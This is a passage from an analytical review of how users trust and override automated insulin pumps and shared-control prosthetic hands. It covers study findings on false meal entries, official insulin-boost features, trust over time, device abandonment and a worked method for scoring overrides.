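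| | Autonomous | Hybrid | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all trials | 85.9% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Success, releases only | 77.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.17 |
| Responsiveness (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Votes for overall preference | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Manual control was significantly more successful than autonomous control (p = 0.042), and the hybrid mode's advantage over autonomous control was just short of significance (p = 0.070). With twelve people and several comparisons, neither p-value is strong evidence. But the pattern is clearer than in the overall figures, because nearly all of the autonomous mode's lower success came from releases.

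Participants felt most in control in the manual mode and found it the least frustrating, yet it got the fewest votes. They also found it tiring, rating its physical demand at 5.2 out of 10, compared with 3.3 for the autonomous mode. The hybrid mode required the least effort overall, although some participants found its automatic grasp adjustments unsettling and others still found the release gesture a burden. People seem to want control over the step that the software does badly and to be willing to give up control over the rest.

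However, the experiment tested triggers rather than overrides. Participants put each object back on the table when the experimenter told them to, so they never had to notice that the software was about to make a mistake. No one tried the mid-air release that had motivated the design.

The hybrid mode would not have let the user stop a mistaken grasp either. The software controls the hand while it is open, and the elbow flap works only once the fingertip sensors detect a secure grip. This check keeps the user from taking over a weak grasp and dropping the object. But if the hand closes on the wrong object, the user cannot make it let go until its grip is secure.

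Zaman and colleagues also built a mode in which a gesture immediately reverses whatever the software is doing. They did not evaluate it formally, but the man with a limb difference tried it and preferred it to the other three modes. For now, it is only a promising idea to test.

Such a mode might appeal to users because the software failed in only 22.1% of releases, so they would have to flap an elbow in roughly one release out of five instead of every time. If an override corrected 73% of those failures, as in the example above, roughly 6% of releases would still fail, compared with about 4% when the user triggers every release. Users would also still have to watch every release, and they could do nothing about a hand that opened too soon.

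### Exercise and the wish to take over

The need for a manual override was one of five main themes in Hjortdahl and colleagues' interviews with four women and one man who used automated insulin delivery. The participants were 41 years old on average and had used it for an average of 14 months. The system worked well for them in everyday life. One participant hardly noticed having diabetes any more, except during exercise.

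The 780G has a temporary target for exercise, which raises the glucose level the algorithm aims for. Several participants found its effect too weak even when they set it well in advance. One wanted a lower target instead, because they needed more insulin during exercise. Others found that the pump responded too slowly to changes in activity intensity, and they switched to manual mode.

Switching to manual mode is an open override. Participants also described less direct methods:

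- Some took the pump off during long or intense exercise to avoid low glucose. Their glucose then rose afterwards, because they had received no insulin. If a pump keeps running while it is disconnected, its record will also include insulin that never reached the body.
- Some ate carbohydrate without entering it, so that the pump would not give a bolus. But the sensor still detects the rise in glucose, and the algorithm responds with more insulin.
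- Some ate, or kept their glucose higher than they wanted, to make the pump resume insulin delivery after it had stopped. The algorithm received accurate readings, but the users had raised their glucose partly to influence it.

The problem could last for days. One participant moved to a more physically active job, and their pump, still adapted to a less active life, drove their glucose too low three or four times a day. When participants with this problem asked for help, the health service advised them to turn the automation off until the pump had adapted. This advice is reasonable, but it returns all the work to people who have become used to automation.

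Users complained most strongly about being unable to get more insulin. After exercise, they sometimes could not take the bolus they wanted for a meal because the pump had suspended delivery in response to low readings. One participant wished they could tell the pump "now I need more insulin, I know it, I can take the responsibility", and offered to sign a document saying so.

Several of these users believed that they controlled their glucose better by hand during exercise, but the study did not compare their sensor data in the two modes, so we don't know whether they were right. The researchers recruited only five volunteers, in 2022 and early 2023. All were well educated, had fairly good glucose control and used the same system. Hjortdahl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with better long-term glucose control felt the need to override their system more often. One possible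 explanation, based on the decision rule, is that skilled users have more to gain from taking over. Another is that people who aim for tight control are less willing to accept a cautious algorithm, whether or not they could do better.

### Twenty grams that nobody ate

If a pump does not give extra insulin on request, the user may be able to get it by entering a false meal. The user in the lunch example has a carbohydrate ratio of 1 unit per 10 grams and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. Their glucose is 210 mg/dL and they want it at 110, which takes 2 units. They enter 20 grams of carbohydrate, eat nothing, and receive 2 units.

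The dose may be right, but the algorithm now has a record of a meal the user didn't eat. With these settings, 20 grams of real food would raise glucose by about 100 mg/dL, and the 2 units would cancel that rise. An algorithm that counts the meal will therefore forecast glucose staying near 210, when it is actually falling toward 110. It may then add insulin for a high reading that the user has already treated.

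The harm from false entries depends on how the algorithm uses them. The 780G's controller takes account of insulin it has already delivered, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)*, a trial protocol. This should give some protection against adding too much. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* explains that CamAPS FX learns from past meal boluses how much insulin the user needs after eating. If glucose drops sharply after several fictitious meals, such an algorithm could lower its estimate of the insulin the user needs for food and then give too little for real meals. The user might respond with more false entries. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect has not been measured.

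*Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* directly tested the effect of too large a meal bolus. Twelve adults ate breakfast once with the correct bolus and once with 130% of it, while the algorithm controlled the rest of their insulin. Nobody's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL after the correct bolus, but two people's did after the larger one, and three people had to eat extra carbohydrate. The larger bolus also appeared to reduce time above 250 mg/dL, from 12.5% to 4.0%, but this difference was not significant. A user who enters a fictitious meal would, unlike these participants, have no food to offset any of the insulin.

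If a user overestimates a meal's carbohydrate, an insulin-only system can compensate for the excessive bolus only by withholding later insulin. In *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, overestimating a meal with 45 grams of carbohydrate raised the median bolus from 4.8 to 8.4 units. The algorithm then reduced median basal insulin from 5.7 to 4.3 units, though this reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). On these figures, it offset well under half of the extra insulin. Unlike ordinary insulin pumps, this system could also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that closed-loop systems cannot mitigate an excessive bolus given for overestimated carbohydrate.

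Even so, clinicians have sometimes recommended false entries. Glucose targets are stricter than usual during pregnancy, but the 780G's target cannot go below 100 mg/dL. If the pump predicts a risk of low glucose, it may also give a smaller meal bolus than the one calculated from the user's carbohydrate ratio, which is termed a "safe meal bolus" in the CRISTAL protocol. To get round this, users in the CRISTAL trial of 89 pregnant women were advised to enter more carbohydrate than they were eating, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*. The 780G improved overnight time in range and reduced low glucose, but the trial missed its main goal of improving time in range over the whole day. Because entering extra carbohydrate was part of a larger package, the trial does not show whether it helped.

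People also enter false data for reasons unrelated to their dose. To mislead parents and clinicians, some of the 15 adolescents in *Exploring the motivations behind misreporting self-measured blood glucose in adolescents* entered invented glucose readings into their pumps, and one tested a friend's blood to make their own results look good. A clinician who finds an implausible entry in a pump's log therefore cannot tell from the entry alone why the user entered it.

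### How common are false entries?

The best available numbers come from *Does minimed 780G insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* (Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues, 2024), which followed 29 people aged 5 to 22 for six months after they switched to the 780G. Participants weighed and recorded everything they ate for three days at the start, and again at three and six months. The researchers compared these diaries with the carbohydrate that participants had announced to the pump.

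| | Announced to the pump, grams a day | Recorded in the diary, grams a day | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, manual mode | 119 | 187 | 0.36 |
| Three months | 221 | 185 | 0.036 |
| Six months | 230 | 184 | 0.011 |

At six months, participants announced about 46 grams more carbohydrate a day than they recorded. At a ratio of 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams, that would mean about 4.6 extra units a day. Atik-Altinok and colleagues speculate that users were entering carbohydrate they did not eat, to bring down high glucose after forgetting to announce a meal.

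Incomplete food diaries could also explain the gap. Participants would have had to leave out about a fifth of the carbohydrate they ate. This is plausible because the median recorded energy intake was only about 1,500 kilocalories a day, in a group that included teenagers and young adults. Two dietitians checked the diaries, but they could not detect food that participants never mentioned.

One argument against this explanation is that the diaries hardly changed over six months while the announced amounts nearly doubled. If participants left out the same share of their food each time, under-recording could not explain the increase. But the starting figure for announced carbohydrate is hard to trust, which greatly weakens this argument. The announced figure is 68 grams below the diary figure, a bigger gap than at six months, yet the paper describes the two as similar. Six participants had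 previously used injections, so some of the early pump data may be incomplete.

Honest counting errors are another possible explanation. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites research in which people overestimated 49% of meals with less than 30 grams of carbohydrate and underestimated 64% of those with 60 grams or more. Errors in both directions could partly cancel out over a day, so they seem less likely to produce a steady surplus. The gap averaged 46 grams, with a standard deviation of 91 grams across participants, so some people probably announced less than they recorded.

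False entries are probably part of the explanation, but the study cannot show how large a part. It also gives little support for its suggestion that tricking the system worsens glucose control. That suggestion is based on a correlation between the carbohydrate people ate and their time below range, which does not measure false entries. Median time in range rose from 79% to 81% over the study.

In *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, by contrast, the carbohydrate that young people entered into a closed-loop app fell from 236 to 184 grams a day over four years. If they simply stopped entering some of their food, the algorithm's record also became less accurate, even though they weren't trying to deceive it.

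A trial in Athens is designed to test whether false entries work. According to TrialX's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System*, it will enrol 40 people aged 7 to 18 who use the 780G and habitually enter fictitious carbohydrate. Each will continue the practice for two weeks and stop for two weeks, in random order, with a two-week run-in before each phase so that the algorithm can adapt. The main outcome is time in range, and participants will log every false entry. The researchers expect no benefit from the practice. Tundra Space's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* (2025) gives a planned completion date of 30 December 2025, but the record from May 2026 still lists the trial as recruiting, and no results have appeared.

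The design may make it easier to find that false entries don't help. During the run-in, the researchers will set the glucose target to its minimum of 100 mg/dL and the duration of insulin action to two hours, which makes the pump correct high glucose more aggressively. Users with those settings have less reason to enter a meal they haven't eaten. A finding of no benefit would show that false entries are unnecessary when the pump is well adjusted, but they might still help someone whose settings are too cautious.

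### Asking for more insulin openly

CamAPS FX offers an official alternative called Boost. The user switches it on for a chosen period, for example during a minor illness, and the algorithm increases insulin delivery by about 35%. The algorithm still responds to sensor readings, and Boost switches itself off once glucose reaches the target. Users can also lower their glucose target or give a manual correction by entering zero carbohydrate in the bolus calculator.

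| Way to get more insulin | When the extra insulin comes | What the algorithm's record contains | If glucose starts to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious 20-gram meal | 2 units at once | A meal that never took place | The algorithm can only reduce later insulin |
| Manual correction | At once | A correction, with no food | The algorithm can only reduce later insulin |
| Boost | Gradually, about 35% more than usual | A period of higher insulin needs | The algorithm reduces delivery, and Boost ends at the target |
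| Lower glucose target | Gradually | The user's actual goal | The algorithm reduces delivery |

Boost addresses two of the steps at which overrides fail. The device interprets the request correctly, and normal control resumes without further action by the user. But Boost cannot make insulin work faster, so it may disappoint someone who wants a high reading to fall within half an hour.

*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) analysed eight weeks of data from 76 people in four trials, comparing days when people used Boost for at least 30 minutes to days when they didn't use it. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.2% of the time on Boost days and 3.3% on the others. Time in range was 9.5 percentage points lower on Boost days, presumably because people used Boost when their glucose was already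 high.

That difference also weakens the evidence on safety. Days with higher glucose should have fewer lows, so an equal amount of low glucose could include some that Boost caused. The analysis also went day by day, so a low after midnight would count towards the day after the Boost that caused it. Ware and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate delayed lows and cannot show whether Boost works.

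A much larger analysis has a similar weakness. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) covered 7,464 users over a year. The typical user switched on Boost about four times a week, for 65 minutes at a time, and average glucose at the start was 229 mg/dL. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL while Boost was on was zero. But insulin acts slowly, so much of the extra dose would take effect after Boost had ended, and any low it caused then would count as time without Boost.

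More reassuringly, Royston and colleagues attributed no episode of severe hypoglycaemia to Boost among these users. One episode did occur while Boost was on, shortly after the user had given too large a manual correction. This user had asked for extra insulin twice for the same high reading. An official override does not prevent such double requests, although an app could warn anyone who switches on Boost soon after a large bolus.

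Ease-off, the opposite function, reduces insulin delivery. People usually switched it on when glucose was still in range, at 114 mg/dL on average, which suggests they were preparing for exercise or trying to prevent a low. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for a median of 7.0% of the time with Ease-off on and 2.1% with neither function on. People use Ease-off when they expect a low, so this difference doesn't mean that it causes lows, but it often comes too late or does too little to prevent them.

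The algorithm's designer, Roman Hovorka, is an author of both analyses. Together, they suggest that Boost is reasonably safe as people use it now. It is not known whether Boost improves glucose control, but a trial that made it available to a random subset of users could test this.

### Repairing the algorithm or misleading it

One view is that overrides give the algorithm information it lacks. A glucose sensor cannot detect that its wearer has started a new job or is about to cycle home. *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* reports interviews with 24 adults, adolescents and parents before they started using a closed-loop system and again three months later. As they came to trust the system, most wanted to collaborate with it, for instance by entering a change of routine or the intensity of an activity.

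The opposing view treats users' departures from the instructions as faults. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026), for example, aims to detect missed meal announcements so that the system can protect the user from their effects. Users do introduce faults when they forget to announce meals, correct the same high reading twice or take pumps off for too long.

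There is little evidence on whether overriding a dose improves the result. In *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, a study of a diabetes app, users accepted 569 of 842 suggested insulin doses, raised 172 and lowered 101. Glucose afterwards did not differ between the three groups. The changes may have been too small to matter, or some may have been good corrections, as when someone raises the dose before a heavy meal and ends up with the same glucose as everyone else. A simple comparison cannot tell these cases apart. With the calculator in *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 people left about nine in ten doses unchanged. Neither count shows whether users changed the right doses, which would require scoring each override.

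The two views conflict less once open overrides are separated from false inputs. A user who switches on Boost or raises the glucose target before a run gives the algorithm accurate information that the sensor could not provide. A user who invents a meal may have equally good reasons and get an equally good dose, but the false record can mislead the algorithm and anyone who later uses that record to adjust the settings. The interviews and the CRISTAL trial both suggest that some users who cannot openly request more insulin will find another way to get it, so a strict limit may be less safe in practice than a somewhat looser one that lets them ask openly.

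False and missing entries can also conceal faults in the equipment. If glucose rises and the record contains no meal, the user may have eaten without announcing it, or the pump may have stopped delivering insulin. *DiabAgent* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI agent controlled insulin for a virtual adolescent girl. Her infusion site leaked repeatedly, so that only 15% of the insulin reached her body. The agent kept attributing her high glucose to unreported food or changing insulin needs. It replaced the infusion set once, nearly 13 hours after the first leak began, and delivery recovered. The leak came back twice, but the agent did not replace the set again and continued to give more insulin. With a reliable meal record, the agent would have had much less reason to suspect unreported food and more reason to suspect a leak.

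## How trust in a device grows and is lost

How often people override a device depends partly on how long they have lived with it. New users of insulin systems tend to watch every dose and step in often, but most who keep using the system relax over time. This evidence comes almost entirely from interviews with users. There is no comparable evidence for automatic hands or scene classifiers.

### Expectations before use

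For *What End Users and Stakeholders Want From Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Naranjo, Suttiratana and colleagues (2017) questioned 284 people in the United States and Britain: 113 adults, 35 adolescents or young adults and 16 children with type 1 diabetes, plus 65 parents and 55 partners. Most knew little about automated systems, and they raised concerns more often than benefits. Above all, they wanted a device they could "set and forget". But parents and people with diabetes of all ages also wanted to be able to override its decisions.

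The two wishes are compatible if the override is a backup that people hope not to need. One adult said they would not worry about the pump if they could take over manually. Their greatest fear, however, was a wrong dose while they were asleep, when an override would be little use. Experience seems to ease this fear. People who had used the systems trusted them more overnight than with meals and exercise, according to the review *Measures of Patient-Reported Expectations, Acceptance, and Satisfaction Using Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*. Insulin needs are steadier at night, so that is a sensible time to trust an algorithm first.

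The 24 people in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* had fairly realistic expectations, perhaps because nine came from families who had already taken part in a closed-loop trial. Before they started, most thought the system would handle high glucose better than low, since it could add insulin but not remove it. They planned to keep watching for lows themselves. In another interview study, *A qualitative study exploring the perspectives of people* (Quintal, Messier and colleagues, 2020), some prospective users said they would trust a system at once and others gradually, but their trust could ultimately depend on how well it performed.

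### The first weeks

Most new users monitor an automated insulin system closely before they trust it. For the 24 people in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, this period typically lasted several weeks, and one adult spent the first week looking at the graphs about every five minutes. Their confidence grew as they saw the algorithm make sensible decisions and respond to high and low glucose faster than they could. In *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, users of an open-source system described a similar period that lasted days.

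Hagan, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*, interviewed 14 users and 12 partners from an NHS England pilot. The users had worn commercial systems for 6 to 9.5 months. Many began with doubts and gained confidence as their results improved, and their partners went through the same change. One partner said the couple "kept thinking that we needed to intervene" until they saw how quickly the system brought her partner's glucose under control. Thirty-two people interviewed after a different hybrid closed-loop trial gave a similar account. They tried to override the system when they did not trust it, and felt less burdened and less stressed when they trusted it.

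Several users later thought their early interventions had done harm. The algorithm in the three-month study learned a person's insulin needs from the previous few days, and one adult realised that giving their own corrections made this harder. A parent who stopped intervening said that the system then "became a lot better". But the algorithm was also adapting during those weeks, so glucose control might have improved even if the parent had kept intervening.

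Early distrust can also be well calibrated, because a new system often performs worse than it will later. Two of the 11 people in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* had more episodes of low blood sugar when they started. Most of the 22 Control-IQ users interviewed by Lawton and colleagues went through an intensive and often long period of repeated setting changes by staff. One had moved their old settings to the new system and put the worse blood sugar control that followed down to teething problems. Staff then found that the carbohydrate ratio, the correction dose and the overnight settings all needed changing.

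That user was too patient, and the parent may have stepped in too soon. Both saw poor glucose readings and couldn't easily tell from those alone whether to wait or act. This is a strong argument for having someone experienced review the data in the first weeks. Participants in Lawton and colleagues' study valued nurses who told them to trust the system, but that advice is good only once the settings are right.

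Some people limited the consequences of a failure while they were learning. In the fully closed-loop study, one participant carried their old pump for the first couple of weeks. Another avoided meeting clients for two weeks, and a third did not work far from home for about a month, so that they could get food quickly if their glucose fell. In the decision rule, they kept K, how bad a failure would be, lower until they had a better estimate of p, the chance that the system would succeed. This let them learn from what the algorithm did at less risk.

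### Trusting a system without stepping back

People may not intervene less as their trust in a device grows. Most of the 24 people in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* expected to leave glucose management largely to their automated insulin system, but after three months only a minority had done so. Most still took an active part, and they wanted more ways to give the system information.

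Typically, users got an alert that their glucose was high, realised they had miscounted or forgotten some carbohydrate, and gave a correction. One adult described seeing a rise on the graph and remembering a cream cake. They took the dose the bolus calculator suggested, knowing that the algorithm would allow for this insulin when it set later doses. The same correction might have been a sign of doubt in the first week, but by the third month it depended on trust, because the user was counting on the algorithm to respond properly to the extra insulin.

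So when these users intervened, they still trusted the system to adjust insulin from the sensor readings, but not to account for a cake or a day off work. This is specificity in Lee and See's sense. One adult wanted a button to tell the system "I'm really busy today. Don't be so harsh", and the Ease-off function in CamAPS FX now roughly provides this.

These participants were mostly educated and highly motivated, which may partly explain why they wanted to stay involved, and the interviews cannot show whether their corrections improved their glucose levels. Lawton and colleagues, who recruited from ordinary NHS waiting lists, found that some users kept making small corrections out of habit, often without conscious thought. One attributed this to "40 years of habit", and another thought the system would do much better "if I could stop tinkering".

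For some users, the wish to collaborate may just be an old habit. A useful test is whether the person knows something that the algorithm does not, such as the fact that they ate the cake. Someone who gives a correction as soon as the graph turns upwards is reacting to the same sensor readings as the algorithm, and may be giving a second dose for the same rise. Training could teach this distinction, instead of telling people either to leave the system alone or to stay in charge.

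### What changes people's trust

An automated insulin system depends on the accuracy of its sensor. Sehgal, De Bock and colleagues (2023), in *User experiences during the transition to calibration-free sensors with remote monitoring*, interviewed 15 people aged 7 to 65 before and after they changed to a new Medtronic sensor. Users had to calibrate the old sensor with regular fingerprick tests, and repeated calibrations could leave them without readings for several hours and set off alarms at night. Ten of the 15 said they trusted the new sensor's readings completely or to a high degree, and the rest had only limited reservations. Three trusted it most at night, and one found it hard to rely on during vigorous exercise.

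The second interviews took place months after the first, so some of this trust may have come from familiarity, as several participants said. The new sensor failed early about as often as the old one, and for many users it lasted three to six days instead of the promised seven. People evidently judged the accuracy of the readings separately from how long the sensor lasted.

Because they trusted the sensor more, many participants now left their fingerprick meters at home. This gives them more freedom, which is one reason to want a better sensor. But the meter is the user's only independent check on the sensor, so a person who no longer carries one will take longer to discover a fault. Trust that was well calibrated when the meter was in daily use can become miscalibrated without the user noticing.

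Alarms affect trust less directly. Nine of Sehgal and colleagues' participants found them useful to some degree, while three had some alarm fatigue. One Control-IQ user had 35 alarms in a day and was "ready to put it in the bin". An alarm that wakes someone for no good reason takes effort to deal with, even if they still trust the doses. If it happens often, they may also stop responding to alarms.

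Suppose only one night alarm in ten signals a real glucose low. A user who assumes the next alarm is false will be right nine times out of ten, so their distrust is well calibrated. They should still get up if a tenth of the harm from an untreated low outweighs the effort of checking, as it usually will. Telling this user to trust the alarm more would mislead them. Fewer false alarms would save effort and make a real one easier to believe.

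Users also want to see why the system gave a dose. Graphs show what the algorithm did and how glucose responded, but not always the reason. Some of the Māori users became mistrustful when they did not understand a decision, for instance when the system's later bolus recommendations counted sugar they had eaten to treat low glucose. *Human Factors and Data Logging Processes With the Use of Advanced Technology* describes existing users of pumps and glucose sensors who would need to understand how a system produced its advice before giving up control to it.

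Cleal (2025), in *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact*, analysed written accounts from 383 users of open-source systems in 29 countries. One wrote that understanding the algorithm and building the system themselves had eased any fears about how it worked. The participants were volunteers from an online community who had already built such a system, so anyone put off by the code would be missing from the sample. Kruger, Deacon and colleagues (2024), in *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes*, interviewed five South Africans aged 15 to 18 and found that seeing their data helped them to trust the system but could also overload and worry them.

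Past experience can help or hinder users of automated insulin systems. Hagan and colleagues' participants found the change to these systems easier if they had used a pump before, because they already knew the basics. Some of Lawton and colleagues' participants found it harder to let the algorithm work because they had long corrected their glucose by hand.

A person's own standard of control matters too. The NHS pilot admitted only people whose long-term glucose levels were well above target, so the system had much room to improve on their own efforts. One man reported the best long-term result of his life. By contrast, a Control-IQ user who described themselves as "a little bit obsessed" with their time in range kept making adjustments to raise it.

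Some users resist a device because they want more control over it, however well it performs. One Control-IQ user "did fight the machine for a good couple of months" because they disliked it acting without them. A woman in *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life Among Loop Users* said she would keep her open-source system rather than switch to a commercial one because it was "more in my control". As with robotic arms and hands, better results alone may not persuade such people, and settings they can change themselves might do more.

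### After something goes wrong

Hagan and colleagues found that failed cannulas (the small tubes that carry insulin under the skin), faulty sensors, lost connections and service outages reinforced people's early doubts. Failures were especially hard for those who did not know what had happened or how to fix it. Continued use often restored confidence. But everyone in the study had kept using the system, so it could not include anyone who had permanently lost trust because of a failure.

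How a user reacts to a problem depends a good deal on what they blame. One Control-IQ user panicked when their glucose fell sharply after meals, and switched the system off. Staff advised them to enter their carbohydrates more precisely, which suggests the meal boluses had been too large. If so, the user had lost trust in the algorithm because of a dose it had calculated from a wrong entry.

A parent in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* had the opposite experience. Their son's glucose went too low in the school holidays, and at first the parent tried to intervene. They then learned that the algorithm relied on about three days of past data and needed time to adjust to a new routine. "The more I understood it, the more I could work with it", the parent said. Knowing about this weakness increased their trust, because they expected bad days when his routine changed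 and did not mistake them for a malfunction. But a family that expects poor control in the holidays may wait too long before checking for a blocked tube.

Two adolescents in Kruger and colleagues' study came to different views of their automated insulin systems after early doubts. Charlotte, 16, said the system had proved "time and time again that it is perfect". William, 17, had concluded that "technology is not perfect", and gave himself a manual bolus when the system did not lower his glucose enough. Both had good glucose control. William's trust seems better calibrated, since no current system is perfect, and he is probably better prepared for a failure.

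### Giving up meal announcements

Users of a fully closed system have to stop counting carbohydrates and giving themselves meal boluses, which many have done several times a day for decades. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* reports interviews with 11 people from the CLEAR trial after eight weeks on such a system. Several had worried a great deal about handing over control. "You think you're the only person who can control it," said one man, who added that people hold on to control even when they are not managing well. Most took a few days to a couple of weeks to adjust, and all 11 trusted the system by the end.

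Users of the automated insulin system described it as a holiday from diabetes. Eating out became much easier because they no longer had to guess what was in a restaurant meal. One man found himself drawn towards junk food because he no longer had to think about each choice. In a questionnaire, all 18 respondents were happy to have their glucose controlled automatically, and 16 spent less time managing their diabetes. However, standard measures of diabetes distress and of confidence about low glucose did not differ significantly from those taken while they used their usual pump.

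One participant said that her blood sugars were "completely under control", although glucose across the trial was in range only half the time. She may have done better than average, but a moderate result can also feel excellent to someone whose control used to be much worse. Comparing a device with what came before can help someone decide whether to use it, but not when to check on it, which depends on how often it fails.

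Adolescents were somewhat less impressed. In *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, 82% were happy with automatic control and 95% would recommend it, but 27% complained about how the algorithm responded, particularly to high glucose. Their expectations scored 81 out of 100 before the trial, and their experience scored 70 afterwards.

Two of the 11 adults wanted to be able to tell the system about a large or sugary meal so that it could act sooner. One of them also wanted to keep full automation for restaurants and evenings when he did not feel like weighing his food. Like the people who corrected for a forgotten cake, they wanted to give the system input when they had useful information and otherwise let it run without them.

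When the trial ended, most participants struggled to go back to counting carbohydrates. Several forgot to bolus at first, and one still sometimes forgot months later. Users still need these skills because the pump can fail, and in the trial its batteries sometimes failed without warning. The user must then take over, possibly after months without practice. In the decision rule, the user's own chance of success, q, can therefore fall the longer the user relies on the device. This makes the device look better by comparison and a failure more dangerous.

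### People who stop

People who abandon a device stop relying on it entirely, but they may do so because it hurts, costs too much or takes too much work, rather than because they distrust it. The figures below come from different groups and periods, so they give only a rough idea of how common abandonment is.

| Device and users | Share who stopped | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G, a first-generation hybrid closed loop | 33% of adults by 12 months; 30% of children by 6 months | Sensor errors, calibration and fingerpricks, too many alarms |
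| Commercial hybrid closed loops, adults in the NHS England pilot | 8.8% | Lack of trust or anxiety, trouble adjusting, cannula and skin problems, erratic glucose |
| Omnipod 5 | 9 people, probably out of about 100, over 12 months | Preference (3), safety concerns related to user error (2), connection problems, skin reaction, pregnancy, moving abroad (1 each) |
| Upper-limb prostheses of all kinds | About 20% in a large review; 44% in a more recent study | Discomfort, weight, limited function |

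The review *Closed-loop systems* gives the figures for the 670G and notes that its successor, the 780G, is much easier to use. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* gives the figures for the Omnipod 5, but the group size is an estimate based on the adverse event rates it reports. The best available figure for current insulin systems is therefore around one user in eleven, compared with about one in three for the 670G. Better hardware probably explains much of the difference, but the users and the support they received also differed.

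Most people who gave up the 670G seem to have objected to the work it required. In an earlier study that Sehgal and colleagues cite, calibration was a factor for 60% of those who stopped using a hybrid closed loop. That figure includes people who believed that their sensors were not calibrated correctly, so they may have resented the fingerpricks, doubted the readings, or both. The reasons for giving up the Omnipod 5 are easier to sort. Distrust may explain some of the three "preferences" and the two safety concerns, but it does not explain the pregnancy, the skin reaction or the move abroad.

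Counting people who stop also misses those who never start. In one demographically diverse group of adults, 31% of those with an automated system never switched the automation on, according to *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*. Others use it only part of the time, and in some younger groups average use fell to 50% within six months. The review lists problems with insurance payments and supplies among the reasons for stopping, along with frustration, disappointment and stress elsewhere in life. The NHS paid for the systems in its pilot, so cost would not show up as a reason there.

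Distrust appears most clearly in people who refuse automation before trying it. *A retrospective observational study evaluating the safety and effectiveness* describes three people with gastroparesis (slow stomach emptying) who had used pumps without automation for an average of 11.6 years. All three declined a closed-loop upgrade because they worried about losing control and did not trust the system. By contrast, the two young people who withdrew while using a closed loop in the trial behind *I Think I Could Have Used It Better* cited mental health and the burden of the study.

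The table's figures for prosthetic hands come from *Design, construction, and evaluation of the BeneFit socket*, which cites earlier research and covers all upper-limb prostheses. The rates of rejection and passive wear given earlier for powered hands alone add up to about half of all users, if both refer to the same group. No such figures exist yet for hands with shared control.

Discomfort, as distinct from distrust, can lead someone to stop wearing a reliable prosthetic hand, for example because the socket chafes. But *Design and Assessment of Bird-Inspired 3D-Printed Models to Evaluate Grasp Mechanics* identifies unreliable handling of everyday objects as a driving cause of rejection, and the review *Upper limb prostheses* reports that users put reliability, comfort and ease of use ahead of dexterity. When a hand does drop things, low trust in it is accurate, and giving it up may be the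 right decision, especially for someone whose other hand can do most tasks. A person who turns off an insulin algorithm has no such substitute and must take back all the work of dosing.

Better technology may not be enough to keep people using prosthetic hands. In the editorial *Beyond the Device*, rehabilitation doctor Toda (2026) cites a recent survey in which technical advances did not significantly change acceptance. Structured training and a say in the choice of device seemed more likely to improve use. Toda concludes that the decisive factors lie with the clinics. One survey can't support so strong a claim, but it fits the experience of the Control-IQ users, many of whom thought they would have struggled without staff to adjust their settings and encourage them through the first weeks.

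## How to measure whether trust matches performance

To find out whether people trust a device as much as they should, researchers need to measure both how much users trusted or relied on it and how well it performed in the same situations. Counting how many people keep the device is not enough. Suppose two people each rate their trust in their insulin system at 4 out of 5, but one system doses well 95% of the time and the other 60%. If both people mean the same thing by a 4, at most one of them is well calibrated, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

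Trust and performance have to be measured in the same situations because people often trust a device more in some situations than in others. Someone who thinks of quiet nights while filling in a questionnaire about their automated insulin system may give a trust rating that is reasonable for nights but much too high for exercise. If researchers compare that rating with the system's average performance over the whole day, they may wrongly conclude that the person trusts it too much.

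### Two hundred decisions

An invented example shows how to score a user's overrides. An insulin system made 200 dosing decisions, and an independent expert later found that 170 were right. The user overrode 40 of the 200 decisions, including 12 that were wrong.

| | Device right | Device wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User let it act | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| User overrode it | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

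Of the user's 40 overrides, 12 (30%) were warranted. The user caught 12 of the 30 errors (40%) and overruled 28 of the 170 correct decisions (16%). Any one of these rates can mislead on its own. If a user overrides only one decision, an obvious error, then 100% of their overrides are warranted, but they miss the other 29 errors.

Suppose that every warranted override fixes the error and that half of the other 28 do harm. The user gains 12 good results and loses 14, so the share of good results falls from 85% to 84%. The user still spots errors better than chance, since 40 random overrides would catch only about six. But correct decisions outnumber errors by almost six to one, so even a user who is fairly good at spotting errors makes many needless overrides. Overriding would improve the results if fewer than 12 of the 28 needless overrides (43%) did harm.

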